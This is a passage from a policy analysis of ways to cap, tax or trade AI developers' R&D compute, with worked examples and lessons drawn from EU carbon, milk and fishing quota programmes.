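| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used to run models for customers | A benchmark for efficiency | A governing body | Less computation and pollution |

### A cap with a rising tax below it

Calero would combine a tax on R&D compute with a hard cap. Small developers would pay nothing. Above some threshold, a company would pay a higher tax on each additional unit of compute than on the last, until it reached the cap, which it could not pay to exceed.

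For the example developer, suppose the tax starts at 800 million GPU-hours and rises steadily to $2 per hour at a cap of 1,200 million. On its usual profit line, the developer stops at 1,059 million and pays $167 million in tax. If R&D turns out to be worth twice as much, it uses the full 1,200 million and pays $400 million. If R&D is worth five times as much, it would use 1,395 million under the same tax without a cap, but the cap limits it to 1,200 million. The regulator can therefore control the total even if it badly misjudges the developer's costs.

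The separate limit on single runs stops a developer from using its whole yearly allowance to train one model. Without it, a developer with 1,200 million GPU-hours could put all of them into one run of about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over 20 times the size of its current largest. That would be within the yearly cap, but the resulting model could be far more capable than anything the regulator had planned for. Calero also thinks that limits on R&D take effect mainly in the medium to long term, so the regulator would have to rely mostly on the limit on single runs at first.

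He thinks the authority should be able to adjust the limits as evidence arrives. Because officials may be too slow, he suggests triggers that tighten the limits automatically when AI passes a set threshold, or a schedule that applies unless somebody overrides it. He gives no figure for the cap or the tax and doesn't estimate how much time they would gain. He concedes that identical caps for every company restrict only the leaders and let the others catch up. Published research and leaks between companies could keep algorithms improving across the field even if every company stays under its cap.

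### Limiting the share of compute

In August, AI Futures Project instead proposed minimum shares for the uses it wants to encourage. Each company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for building better models.

To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, auditors would mainly check that the company publishes the code and results. A company could still do capabilities research with this compute, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group acknowledges that a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to keep it secret, making the research less relevant. It therefore proposes some exceptions to the publication requirement, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture. The group would also start the minimum at about 5%, low enough to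 do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked.

Dean and Larsen published the simpler 15% cap in November. It would start in January 2027, and they roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so even faster, and AI abilities come to far exceed those of humans.

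The group's forecasts for this are very early. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that without a deliberate slowdown, there will probably be an AI in 2027 so good at research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. They rely partly on METR's study of Anthropic, including METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration there.

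*AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post by Ron Bodkin (2026), describes two assumptions in the group's model. The first is that compute multiplies by about 2.8 each year, whatever happens to AI progress. The second is that AI systems' research taste (their judgement about which experiments are worth running) improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. For the August proposal, the group also assumed that the limits begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, and that safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

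Changing one assumption can shift the dates by more than the year the cap is supposed to gain. Bodkin thinks AI will be slower to learn to judge whether a result that looks good in tests has real value, because that is hard to measure. When he cuts the improvement in this judgement to half a standard deviation a year, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. Other sceptics doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their main argument, that research ideas get harder to find and each further gain needs much more money and compute.

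The simple delay formula gives a shorter delay than the one-year estimate, but it understates the delay somewhat, so a year is plausible. Cutting the example developer's R&D share from 64% to 15% reduces its R&D compute 4.3-fold. By the formula, that delays the developer by about nine months if algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and by about six if they improve twice as fast. Dean and Larsen think even a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something longer-lasting.

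A cap on American companies would also reduce their lead over Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites estimates that leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, that this should put them about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese developers close half of that gap by copying American models. If American R&D compute fell 4.3-fold, the compute advantage would shrink to less than fourfold. On the same scale, that would put American developers about six months ahead, or three if copying still closes half the gap. This fits ChinaTalk's view that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

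### Why a share cap loosens as the fleet grows

A 15% share permits the example developer 131 million GPU-hours of R&D this year. After its fleet triples, the same share permits 394 million. The table compares this with the August proposal and with an absolute cap that freezes R&D at this year's level:

| Year | Whole fleet (million GPU-hours) | R&D with no limit | 15% share | 5% share | Absolute cap at this year's use |
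|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 876 | 561 | 131 | 44 | 561 |
| Next year | 2,628 | 1,682 | 394 | 131 | 561 |
| Year after | 7,884 | 5,046 | 1,183 | 394 | 561 |

The 15% cap is severe at first, but by the third year it allows twice as much R&D as the developer does now, and R&D compute is growing as fast as it would with no limit. The cap therefore causes a mostly one-off delay, as does repeating a 20% cut every year. The freeze has no effect this year, but by the third year it removes almost 90% of the R&D the developer would otherwise do. To hold R&D at 131 million GPU-hours while the fleet triples each year, a share cap would have to fall from 15% to 5% and then to 1.7%.

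AI Futures Project sees a related problem with any constant share. Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak, but the group thinks time is worth more later, when the risks are higher and AI systems can help with safety research.

One remedy is to combine the cap with a deployment lag, which bars a company from using its models for AI research until they reach a certain age. The group's August proposal suggests nine months, compared with Anthropic's 14 days. In its modelling, a lag slows progress less than the minimum shares do at first, but more at higher levels of capability. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) rates caps as about equal to lags or slightly better, and favours having both if that is politically possible.

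A share cap also lets larger companies do more R&D. For every 85 chips a developer adds for customers, it may add 15 for R&D, so a company with ten times the example developer's fleet could do 1,314 million GPU-hours of R&D this year under the same 15% rule. A research company could raise its limit by merging with a company that mainly serves customers, so R&D could increase without any new chips.

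Still, a share has practical advantages besides keeping the size of the fleet secret. Nobody has to negotiate a new number each year, and the possible jump in R&D when the limit ends doesn't grow over time. A developer that returns from 15% to 64% increases its R&D 4.3-fold in any year, whereas ending the freeze would allow a threefold jump next year and a ninefold jump the year after.

That doesn't fully answer Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which criticises AI Futures Project's longer-term plan for a US-China deal. The paper argues that the deal would create an overhang by halting software progress while the world builds huge amounts of compute. Under the 15% cap, the example developer would have 6,701 million GPU-hours outside capabilities work in the third year, more than seven times what its entire fleet provides today.

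A cap set as a share is probably better for companies that want to restrain themselves soon and don't trust each other with their chip counts. A government that can demand those counts would do better with an absolute cap that rises on a published schedule. The government would then decide how fast R&D grows, rather than letting it depend on how many chips companies buy.

### Limiting every training run in the world

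The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The example developer's largest run, at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 80 times the limit. Some openly available models also exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

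Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. This threshold is reasonable given the limits on training. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. The example developer's 100,000 chips could do the larger run in seven hours. One small hidden cluster is therefore not much of a threat, but somebody with many of them might be if the clusters could work together.

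The United States and China would lead the coalition and check each other's compliance. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, officials would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the sites. The researchers want other countries to join because they think a pause by the US alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and an agreement between only the US and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

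A fixed limit on training also gets weaker as algorithms improve. If they become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the example developer's current largest run in under five years. The draft therefore restricts algorithm research as well, which is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips because researchers can think and write without a data centre. The authors believe their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, though they admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. They also believe further progress could undermine the plan, and progress has been fast since 2025.

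### Permits that developers can trade

Christoph proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute for those runs, and require developers to hold permits for what they use. Developers could trade the permits, so that the compute goes to whoever values it most. He expects random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion, and would spend some of the money from permit auctions on auditing and testing in poorer countries.

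Calero objects that units of compute are not equally harmful. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it, but an hour of R&D at the leading AI developer is not interchangeable with an hour at a startup.

Trading could make this worse, because even a market that works as intended can speed up the most dangerous project. Suppose four developers each hold permits for 300 million GPU-hours, and the leader buys 100 million from each of the others. The total is still 1,200 million, but the leader has doubled its R&D compute, which puts it about four months ahead of where it would have been.

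Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm, so he proposes weighting permits by risk. Outside evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer after assessing its safeguards and the potential for misuse. If two developers each plan a run of 100 million GPU-hours, one with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 80 million permits and one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150 million. At $1 per permit, the second would save $70 million by becoming as safe as the first. A high multiplier for the leading developer could also stop it from buying up everyone else's permits cheaply.

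But the developer needs its permits before training starts, when evaluators have no new model to test. They would have to judge it from the previous model and from the company's security and safety practices, which is least reliable when a run produces abilities that nobody expected. Multiplying the compute by a constant also doesn't capture a jump in harm as runs get larger, because ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP may be far less dangerous than one run of 10²⁶. The regulator would still need a separate limit on single runs.

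The weights also loosen the cap on compute. If the regulator issues 1,200 million permits and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.5, developers can use 2,400 million GPU-hours in total. That is fine if each GPU-hour is half as dangerous, but if developers have only become better at passing evaluations, the regulator has allowed twice the danger it intended. Christoph compares the system to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and admits that those rules also involve trade-offs between measurement, gaming and enforcement.

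### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi also propose a market, but their cap would apply to running models, not to training them. They fear that limiting development would be harsh and unrealistic and would hurt research. They aim to cut pollution and help universities and small companies compete, rather than to slow AI.

Each year a governing body would give every large company free allowances equal to

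output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the company's FLOP, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. The authority can use the assistance factor to favour or penalise particular companies. Efficient companies would have allowances left over, which they could sell or save for later years.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would run fewer FLOP under this system. In their model, a company uses x FLOP, suffers a loss in performance of 1/xᵏ, where k measures how quickly extra computation helps, and pays a cost of a for each FLOP. The best amount is

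x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If using a FLOP also means giving up allowances worth b, the best amount falls to

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and an allowance price equal to the running cost, the company runs 29% fewer FLOP. The proof is correct, but it takes the allowance price as given and holds each company's allocation fixed. Under the proposed formula, allocations grow with a company's recent output. A company can therefore get more allowances later by running more FLOP this year, which weakens the incentive to cut compute, just as a rolling baseline weakens a payment.

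The cap limits the wrong activity for anyone who wants slower AI development. If the example developer cut its 166 million GPU-hours of customer traffic by 29% and moved the chips to research, its R&D would grow by about 9%. The lost customer revenue might slow its later investment, but AI Futures Project's minimum for serving customers pushes chips away from R&D much more directly.

Bornstein and Bedi argue that American restrictions on chip exports pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. Developers under any of the caps described here would have the same reason to get more out of each hour of compute. Any efficiency gains would be useful in themselves, but they would make a limit on training compute less effective.

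### Combining a cap with payments

A cap can reduce what a funder pays by serving as the baseline for payments. Suppose the law limits the example developer to 1,200 million GPU-hours and a funder offers $1.50 for each hour below that. Given its profit line, the developer cuts its use to 959 million hours and receives $362 million. This leaves it $60 million better off than under the cap alone, so it should accept. Without the cap, the baseline would have been a forecast of 1,682 million hours, and the funder would have paid $1,085 million for the developer to reach the same level.

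The funder also no longer has to forecast anything, as long as the cap is below what the developer would otherwise use. If the developer had planned to use only 1,000 million GPU-hours, the first 200 million hours of credited reduction would cost the funder $300 million without reducing the developer's compute use.

When developers can trade allowances, the funder has to make sure that nobody uses the allowances it pays to free up. If the funder pays one developer to do less R&D but lets that developer keep its allowances, the developer can sell them to a rival. Total compute then stays the same, and the developer gets paid twice. The simplest solution is for the funder to buy allowances and cancel them. A foundation could do this without negotiating with any developer, although its purchases would push up the price of allowances.

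A government can also hold a payment in reserve. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If AI crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more quickly. They prefer to prepare now and act only if necessary, partly because they are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm.

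They also want policies that don't put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A cap set at a fixed fraction of past use would disadvantage them. Under an 80% cap, a developer that used 561 million GPU-hours last year could use 449 million, while one that voluntarily limited itself to 400 million could use only 320 million. Because of its restraint, the second developer would be allowed 129 million fewer GPU-hours in every year of the cap. The authority could avoid this by giving similar companies equal limits or by crediting documented pauses.

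Calero would reward developers with compute instead of money, by raising the cap for any company with an approved safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company can handle faster progress safely. Raising the cap from 1,200 million to 1,300 million GPU-hours is worth about $90 million to the example developer, or about $900 million if R&D is worth ten times as much. This could fund a lot of safety work at no cost to taxpayers.

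It also gives the company a $900 million incentive to persuade the reviewers. AI Futures Project thinks limits based on assessed risk would be the best system if a government ran them well, but it expects companies to press assessors to call their models safe. It also warns that a government could use these assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder with a compute limit that applies equally to everyone. If every company's safety case succeeds, total compute rises by the sum of the bonuses. The authority could prevent this by holding back perhaps a tenth of the total cap at the start and granting bonuses only from that reserve.

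## What quota programmes show

Nobody has yet capped AI developers' compute, but governments have capped other things for decades. The European Union has limited greenhouse gas emissions since 2005 and limited milk production from 1984 to 2015. Countries such as Iceland and New Zealand divide their annual fish catch into shares that fishers can trade. For each programme, governments had to decide how many allowances to issue, who got them, whether holders could sell them, and how to punish overuse.

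### Carbon allowances and a cap set too high

The EU Emissions Trading System covers power stations, factories, airlines and, more recently, ships. Each year, operators must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, national governments gave nearly all the allowances away. They had few reliable records of past emissions and relied heavily on industry forecasts, which were too high.

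The first audited figures came out in spring 2006 and showed that companies had emitted less than their allowances permitted. The price of an allowance fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. Companies couldn't save allowances for the next phase, so by late 2007 an allowance was worth a few cents and cutting another tonne of emissions earned a company almost nothing.

A second glut followed the 2008 financial crisis, when factories produced less. Companies could save unused allowances, and by 2013 they held about two billion, equal to roughly a year's emissions. Regulators then made the cap fall faster, and in 2019 they started a reserve that takes allowances off the market when companies hold too many. Under its original rules, the reserve withheld allowances if more than 833 million were unused and released 100 million if fewer than 400 million were.

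The penalty has worked better than the original cap. Since 2008 a company has had to pay €100, later adjusted for inflation, for each tonne it emits without an allowance. It also has to hand in the missing allowance the following year, so paying the fine doesn't exempt it from the cap.

Emissions from the sectors covered by the EU Emissions Trading System fell 1.3% in 2025, to half their 2005 level, according to Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). The target for 2030 is a 62% cut from the 2005 level. The 2025 fall was much smaller than the 5% that Agence Europe's *ETS* reported for 2024.

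The system caused only part of that halving. Governments also subsidised wind and solar power, and recessions closed factories. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* (2026) reports that industrial emissions fell by 2.5% in 2025, again partly because construction and other sectors were less active.

Studies designed to isolate the system's effect find a much smaller one. Bayer and Aklin (2020) compared covered sectors with uncovered ones and estimated that the system prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues matched covered plants in four countries with similar uncovered ones and found that the system cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012. Both estimates would be too high if some production moved from covered plants to uncovered ones. Still, they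 suggest the system reduced emissions even while allowances were cheap.

The first lesson for compute is to measure its use before issuing any quotas. This should be easier than it was for carbon, because a compute cap might cover only a dozen companies. Germany alone has 1,794 power and industrial plants in the EU's emissions trading system, according to Umweltbundesamt's *European Emissions Trading*. A year of audited compute reports would give the authority better data than European governments had in 2005.

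A cap that starts too high is also less of a problem when demand grows quickly. Suppose the authority sets a cap 50% above what developers currently use. If their use triples every year, they reach the cap in about four and a half months, and after two years they want six times what it allows. Europe needed a reserve because demand for allowances kept falling short of supply. A compute authority is more likely to face developers who want it to loosen a tight cap.

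Saved allowances are more dangerous for compute than for carbon. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies keep unused allowances for later years, as the EU does. If the example developer had a cap of 1,200 million GPU-hours and saved 200 million in each of three years, it could use 1,800 million in the fourth. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whichever year a factory emits it, but a sudden 80% jump in R&D compute, from 1,000 million GPU-hours to 1,800 million, could be what the cap is supposed to prevent. Compute allowances should therefore expire at the end of each year. Developers would then hurry to use their leftover hours each December, but they could never exceed the year's cap.

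The EU's rule that a company must make up its excess the next year might not deter a developer either, because one that expects to win the race this year won't mind giving up GPU-hours next year.

### Milk quotas and a levy that Italy didn't collect

The EU's predecessor introduced milk quotas in 1984 to deal with persistent surpluses, as Bobek explains in his opinion for the EU's Court of Justice in *Caseificio Sociale San Rocco and Others* (2019). Each country divided its national quota among its farmers, mostly according to what they had produced before. If the country exceeded its quota, the farmers responsible owed a levy. *Italy facing EU court for failure to collect €1.34bn milk quota superlevies* (DairyReporter, 2015) gives the levy as €27.83 per 100 kg, or about 28 cents a kilogram. That is more than the 26 cents a kilogram that farmers were getting for their milk in the summer of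 2016.

A levy this high made quotas valuable. Suppose milk sells for 32 cents a kilogram and costs 20 cents to produce. A farmer with spare quota earns 12 cents on an extra kilogram, while a farmer without it loses about 16 cents after the levy. The farmer without spare quota would therefore pay up to 12 cents a year for the right to produce that kilogram. Many countries let farmers sell or lease their quotas, so those who were producing in the early 1980s had received a free asset that newcomers had to buy from them.

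The value depended on how long people expected the quotas to last. With five years left, the right to produce that extra kilogram each year would be worth at most 60 cents, and on 31 March 2015, when the quotas ended, it was worth nothing. Owners of long-lasting allowances have good reason to lobby against ending a cap. An authority that issues compute allowances one year at a time avoids some of this lobbying and can lower the cap without taking away anything a company has paid for.

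Italy exceeded its quota every year from 1995 to 2009. The European Commission says that the Italian state paid €2.305 billion in levies for those years, which it should have recovered from the farmers. When the Commission took Italy to court in 2015, €1.34 billion was still outstanding.

The Italian farmers who owed the most were the least willing to pay. For the levies from 1995 to 2002, Italy offered up to 14 equal yearly instalments without interest. At 5% interest, paying in 14 instalments would cost a farmer only about 71% of the levy in present value. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2018), 15,431 farmers accepted, owing €345 million, or about €22,000 each. About 8,000 others refused, owing about €1 billion, or €125,000 each. Those who accepted paid almost everything on time.

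Italy also collected poorly when nothing prevented it from collecting. After missing a payment, 991 farms lost the right to pay in instalments. They still owed €18.3 million, of which Italy recovered only €5 million. These farmers had given up their right to go to court when they joined the scheme, so the Commission blamed the Italian administration.

The Court of Justice ruled against Italy in January 2018. According to Eunews, the court criticised Italy for having lacked adequate legal and administrative means of recovering the levy for over 12 years. Farmers and the state are still settling the debts. Ratio Agricoltura's *Legge di bilancio 2026* (2026) describes this year's terms, which let farmers pay over ten years and raise the maximum discount on the debt from 10% to 15%. The farmers who refused to pay in 2004 may therefore end up with better terms than those who agreed.

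Collection matters as much as detection when an authority sets a fine. If v is what a developer gains from an hour above its cap, q the chance that the auditor detects it, and p the share of fines that the authority actually collects, the fine has to exceed

v / (q × p)

If v is $10 and the chance of detection is 90%, an authority that collects all the fines it imposes needs to set them at just over $11.11 per GPU-hour. If it collects only a fifth of the money, it needs a fine of $55.56, and a larger fine may be even harder to collect.

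Having only a few developers reduces the paperwork, but governments could still be unwilling to penalise their own companies. Italy paid the EU itself rather than confront thousands of farmers, and a government might be even more reluctant to fine the company that it hopes will win an international AI race. An international cap therefore needs a penalty that doesn't rely on the home government, such as a halt to deliveries of new chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so the states where they operate could enforce this.

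The milk rules tried to simplify collection of the levy by requiring dairies to deduct it from what they paid farmers. A cloud provider could similarly cut off a customer that has used up its allowances. But this method relies on the dairy or cloud provider being independent of the farmer or customer. Blitz Quotidiano reports that in 2013 an Italian court found the managers of several milk producers' cooperatives in Piedmont liable for using accounting tricks to avoid the levy. Google and SpaceX both develop AI and rent out chips, so they would be in the same position as those cooperatives.

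When the quotas ended in 2015, deliveries grew that year by only about 2% across the EU, but by about 13% in Ireland, where the quotas had held farmers back more. The EU had prepared for the change by raising quotas 1% a year from 2009. Prices still fell sharply, partly because of Russia's import ban, and in 2016 the EU began paying farmers to produce less. In EFA News' *Latte/2. Copagri* (2026), the head of an Italian farm organisation calls for another EU programme of voluntary cuts.

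Compute could rise much faster after a cap ends than milk production could. A calf takes about two years to start producing milk, which limits how quickly farmers can expand, but a developer can move chips from serving customers to R&D in days. Raising the limit a little each year, as the EU did, would therefore be more important for compute than it was for milk.

### Fishing quotas and what a cap can do by itself

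Fishers who compete for a shared catch have a reason to take fish before others do, even if they would all earn more by leaving enough to breed. Many governments therefore set a total allowable catch for the year. Under individual transferable quotas, each fisher owns a percentage of that total and can sell it. As the stock recovers, the total rises and the percentage becomes more valuable, so owners benefit from restraint.

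Costello, Gaines and Lynham (*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, 2008) tested whether transferable quotas prevent fisheries from collapsing, using records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10% of its previous record. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed. The share was about half as large among the 121 fisheries that had adopted transferable quotas by then as among the rest.

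Countries don't adopt quotas at random, so the researchers also compared quota fisheries with others that had been similarly likely to adopt them, judging by their ecosystem, genus or species. Without quotas, the share of collapsed fisheries grew by about 0.5 percentage points a year. Quotas offset nearly all of that annual increase. The researchers calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003.

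Later researchers doubted that quotas explained all of the improvement. In *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, Isaksen and Richter (2018) found that fisheries that later adopted quotas had already been developing differently from the others. A government may introduce quotas because a fishery is healthy and there are profits to share, or because it is in trouble. To separate the effect of quotas from these differences, they looked at whether a country had used quotas for other things, such as forests, hunting or pollution, because such a country is more likely to adopt fishing quotas for reasons unrelated to its fish.

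Quotas made a fishery's collapse an estimated 7 to 8% less likely on average. The benefit took about ten years to appear and grew to 21% after 26 years. Quotas also worked better when fishers could trade them and when the country protected property well. The method may not fully isolate the effect of quotas, since a country that manages its forests with quotas may also be better at managing fish in other ways. In the small sample with data on the fish stocks themselves, the effect was similar but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

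Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, separated the effect of dividing up the catch from the effect of limiting it at all. They examined 345 fish stocks between 2000 and 2004:

| How the authority limits fishing | Share of stocks overfished |
|---|---|
| Total catch limit, divided into individual shares | 9% |
| Total catch limit only | 13% |
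| Limits on effort, such as days at sea, or on fish size | 41% |

Most of the difference comes from limiting the total catch, and dividing it into shares adds little. The researchers found no sign that either method increased the amount of fish in the sea. Region mattered more than anything else they measured, so part of the gap between 13% and 41% may be due to where governments use each method.

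The last row is the most relevant to AI, because a compute cap resembles a limit on days at sea. Fishers with fewer days buy bigger engines and better sonar to catch more fish per day, much as developers can offset a compute limit with better algorithms. The equivalent of a catch limit would be a limit on capability, such as the perplexity limit that OpenAI proposed, but developers can't measure capability as directly as port officials can weigh fish.

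Fishing quotas also give fishers a financial reason for restraint that a compute cap wouldn't give developers. A fisher who owns 2% of the catch gains when the stock recovers, but a developer that trains less this year owns nothing that becomes more valuable as a result, and may fall behind its rivals. A compute cap would therefore have to rely on enforcement.

Fishing quotas also give people new reasons to cheat. If a fisher may land only ten tonnes, he earns more by throwing small, cheap fish back and filling the quota with large ones. The discarded fish often die, but they don't count against his quota. He can also land fish at night or report a valuable species as a cheap one. Isaksen and Richter mention the incentive to discard but don't measure how much fishers discard. Hidden discards would make fishers look more compliant than they are in Melnychuk and colleagues' comparison of catches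 with quotas.

A developer could cheat in similar ways by leaving failed training runs out of its total or, more seriously, by labelling R&D as customer service.

Tradable quotas usually end up with fewer owners, according to Isaksen and Richter. This is often unpopular, particularly where working fishers have to lease quota from owners who no longer fish, but they note that a smaller group may cooperate more easily. The review *Taking Stock of Catch Shares* describes long disputes over consolidation, outside ownership and lost jobs, with largely anecdotal evidence on both sides. Some fisheries limit how much quota one owner may hold, and Terra Daily's *New Study Offers Solution To Global Fisheries Collapse* (2008) reports that such limits have helped ports survive in some cases.

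### Who gets the compute allowances and who can buy them

Carbon, milk and fishing authorities have all given each company free allowances in proportion to its past use, a method Bornstein and Bedi call grandfathering. Existing companies like this because the allowances are valuable, but it works badly in an industry that grows quickly.

Suppose the government caps the example developer and one rival at a combined 2,400 million GPU-hours of R&D next year. Without the cap, each would use 1,682 million, and R&D is worth the same to both. The only difference is that the rival expanded a year earlier, so last year it used 1,682 million and the example developer used 561 million. If the government divides the allowances by last year's use, the rival gets 1,800 million and the example developer gets 600 million.

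The rival now has more allowances than it can use. If the companies can't trade, the cap doesn't restrict the rival, and all the reduction comes from the company that expanded later. If they trade in a competitive market, each ends up with 1,200 million hours, because an extra hour is then worth $1 to both. The example developer has to pay the rival $600 million to reach that level.

But a market with one seller isn't competitive. On the same profit lines, the rival does best by selling only 400 million allowances at about $1.41 each. It then earns more than it would without a cap and also does 40% more R&D than the example developer. The table compares these outcomes with two other ways of handing out the allowances:

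| Allocation | Example developer's R&D (million GPU-hours) | Rival's R&D (million GPU-hours) | Change in example developer's profit | Change in rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By past use, no trading | 600 | 1,682 | −$1,214 million | None |
| By past use, competitive trading | 1,200 | 1,200 | −$841 million | +$359 million |
| By past use, rival sets the price | 1,000 | 1,400 | −$1,048 million | +$483 million |
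| Equal shares | 1,200 | 1,200 | −$241 million | −$241 million |
| Auction at $1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | −$1,441 million | −$1,441 million |

If companies know in advance that their allowances will depend on last year's use, they can also inflate that use, as they can with a payment baseline. If the example developer had filled its 61 million idle hours with pointless experiments, it would have received about 48 million more allowances, all of which would otherwise have gone to its rival. An earlier base period prevents this but still favours whichever company was larger then.

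Equal shares avoid both problems when the companies are similar. When they aren't, equal shares let the smaller ones catch up, and a large company may split itself in two to claim a second share. An auction doesn't reward past growth, and the government keeps the money. But if there are only a few bidders, they could agree to bid low, or the richest could outbid everyone else.

Buying up a rival's allowances might cost little compared with what a leading developer is worth. The example developer would lose about $2.7 billion in profit if it gave up all 1,200 million hours of its R&D for a year, which is 0.2% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking. The developer would probably ask for much more, since it would be dropping out of the competition, but a leader that expects to dominate the industry could afford the higher price.

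The authority could limit the share of allowances one company may hold, as some fisheries do with quotas. With a 30% limit, at least four companies would have to take part for the industry to use the whole cap. The limit would have to count subsidiaries and close partners together. It should be easier to enforce than in fishing, because the authority could approve each trade.

It may be simpler to ban trading. The usual argument for trading is that it moves allowances to whoever gets the most out of them. If an hour of R&D turned out to be worth 50 cents more than expected to one of these two developers and 50 cents less to the other, trading from equal shares would increase their combined profits by about $120 million. It would also move 241 million hours of R&D from the second developer to the first. For a government worried about how far ahead the leading AI developer gets, keeping the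 allowances where it put them is probably worth the loss of $120 million in profits.

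## Who pays, and what the law allows

Paying developers to use less training compute requires a funder, whereas a cap with free allowances needs no budget. Even the example developer's 20% cut would cost $841 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and slowing the whole industry would cost many times more.

| Payer | Source of the money | Incentive it creates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Taxes or borrowing | Developers lobby for a better price, though the threat of a compulsory limit can hold it down | Voters may not want to pay rich companies |
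| Group of states | A contribution from each treasury | Each state waits for the others to pay | Agreement takes a long time |
| Philanthropic funders | Donations and endowments | Developers with the least to give up accept first | Too little money and no power to compel anyone |
| Rival developers | Their own profits | The payer gains a lead over the company it pays | Probably illegal |
| Levy on the industry | Charges on the heaviest users of R&D compute | Each GPU-hour costs money above a benchmark and earns money below it | The heaviest users won't volunteer |

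### Governments and foundations

The US government could afford a programme but is unlikely to start one soon. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes the president's promise to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Democrats will control the next Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bills that members of both parties are preparing. For frontier AI, those bills rely on audits, emergency shutdown orders and outright bans. Senator Mark Warner proposes a fund that would draw on revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres, but it would pay to retrain workers rather than to reduce training compute.

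The US government subsidises AI expansion. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct investments, tax credits for data centres, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. That loan alone is larger than the example developer's payment. A government that wanted less training could first withdraw this kind of support, which would save money but also make serving customers more expensive.

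Several states could share the cost, since all of them benefit from a delay. Suppose the example developer's cut is worth $300 million to each of ten states. Together they would gain $3 billion for $841 million, but no state would pay $841 million alone for a $300 million benefit, and each would prefer that the other nine paid. An agreement that takes effect only once enough states have signed reduces this problem.

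A foundation can act faster than any of them, but few have the money. If a private foundation gives money to a company, American tax law requires it to make sure the company spends the money on a charitable purpose. That is hard to do when the company could use the money to buy chips. A foundation would probably do better to pay for auditors or a small trial.

### A scheme that funds itself

In a feebate, the authority charges developers that use more than a benchmark and pays those that use less. If each developer i uses xᵢ GPU-hours, the benchmark is B and the rate is t, the developer pays

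t(xᵢ − B)

A negative result is a payment to the developer. The charges cover the payments exactly when B equals the developers' average use.

Take the example developer and a rival for which R&D is worth twice as much at the margin. Each would use 1,682 million GPU-hours next year without the scheme. At $1 per GPU-hour, the example developer cuts its use to 1,200 million and the rival to 1,441 million, so the benchmark that balances the sums is about 1,320 million:

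| | Example developer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| R&D under the scheme (million GPU-hours) | 1,200 | 1,441 |
| Profit lost by doing less R&D | $241 million | $120 million |
| Transfer | Receives $120 million | Pays $120 million |
| Total change in profit | −$120 million | −$241 million |

Under the feebate, both companies cut exactly as much as they would under a $1 tax, which would have charged them $2.6 billion. An outside funder paying $1 for each hour below their forecasts would have spent $723 million. The feebate needs no outside money, but the companies still lose $361 million between them.

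A voluntary version would therefore work only if each company valued the other's slowdown at least as much as its own loss. Otherwise the rival would leave, and nobody would pay the example developer.

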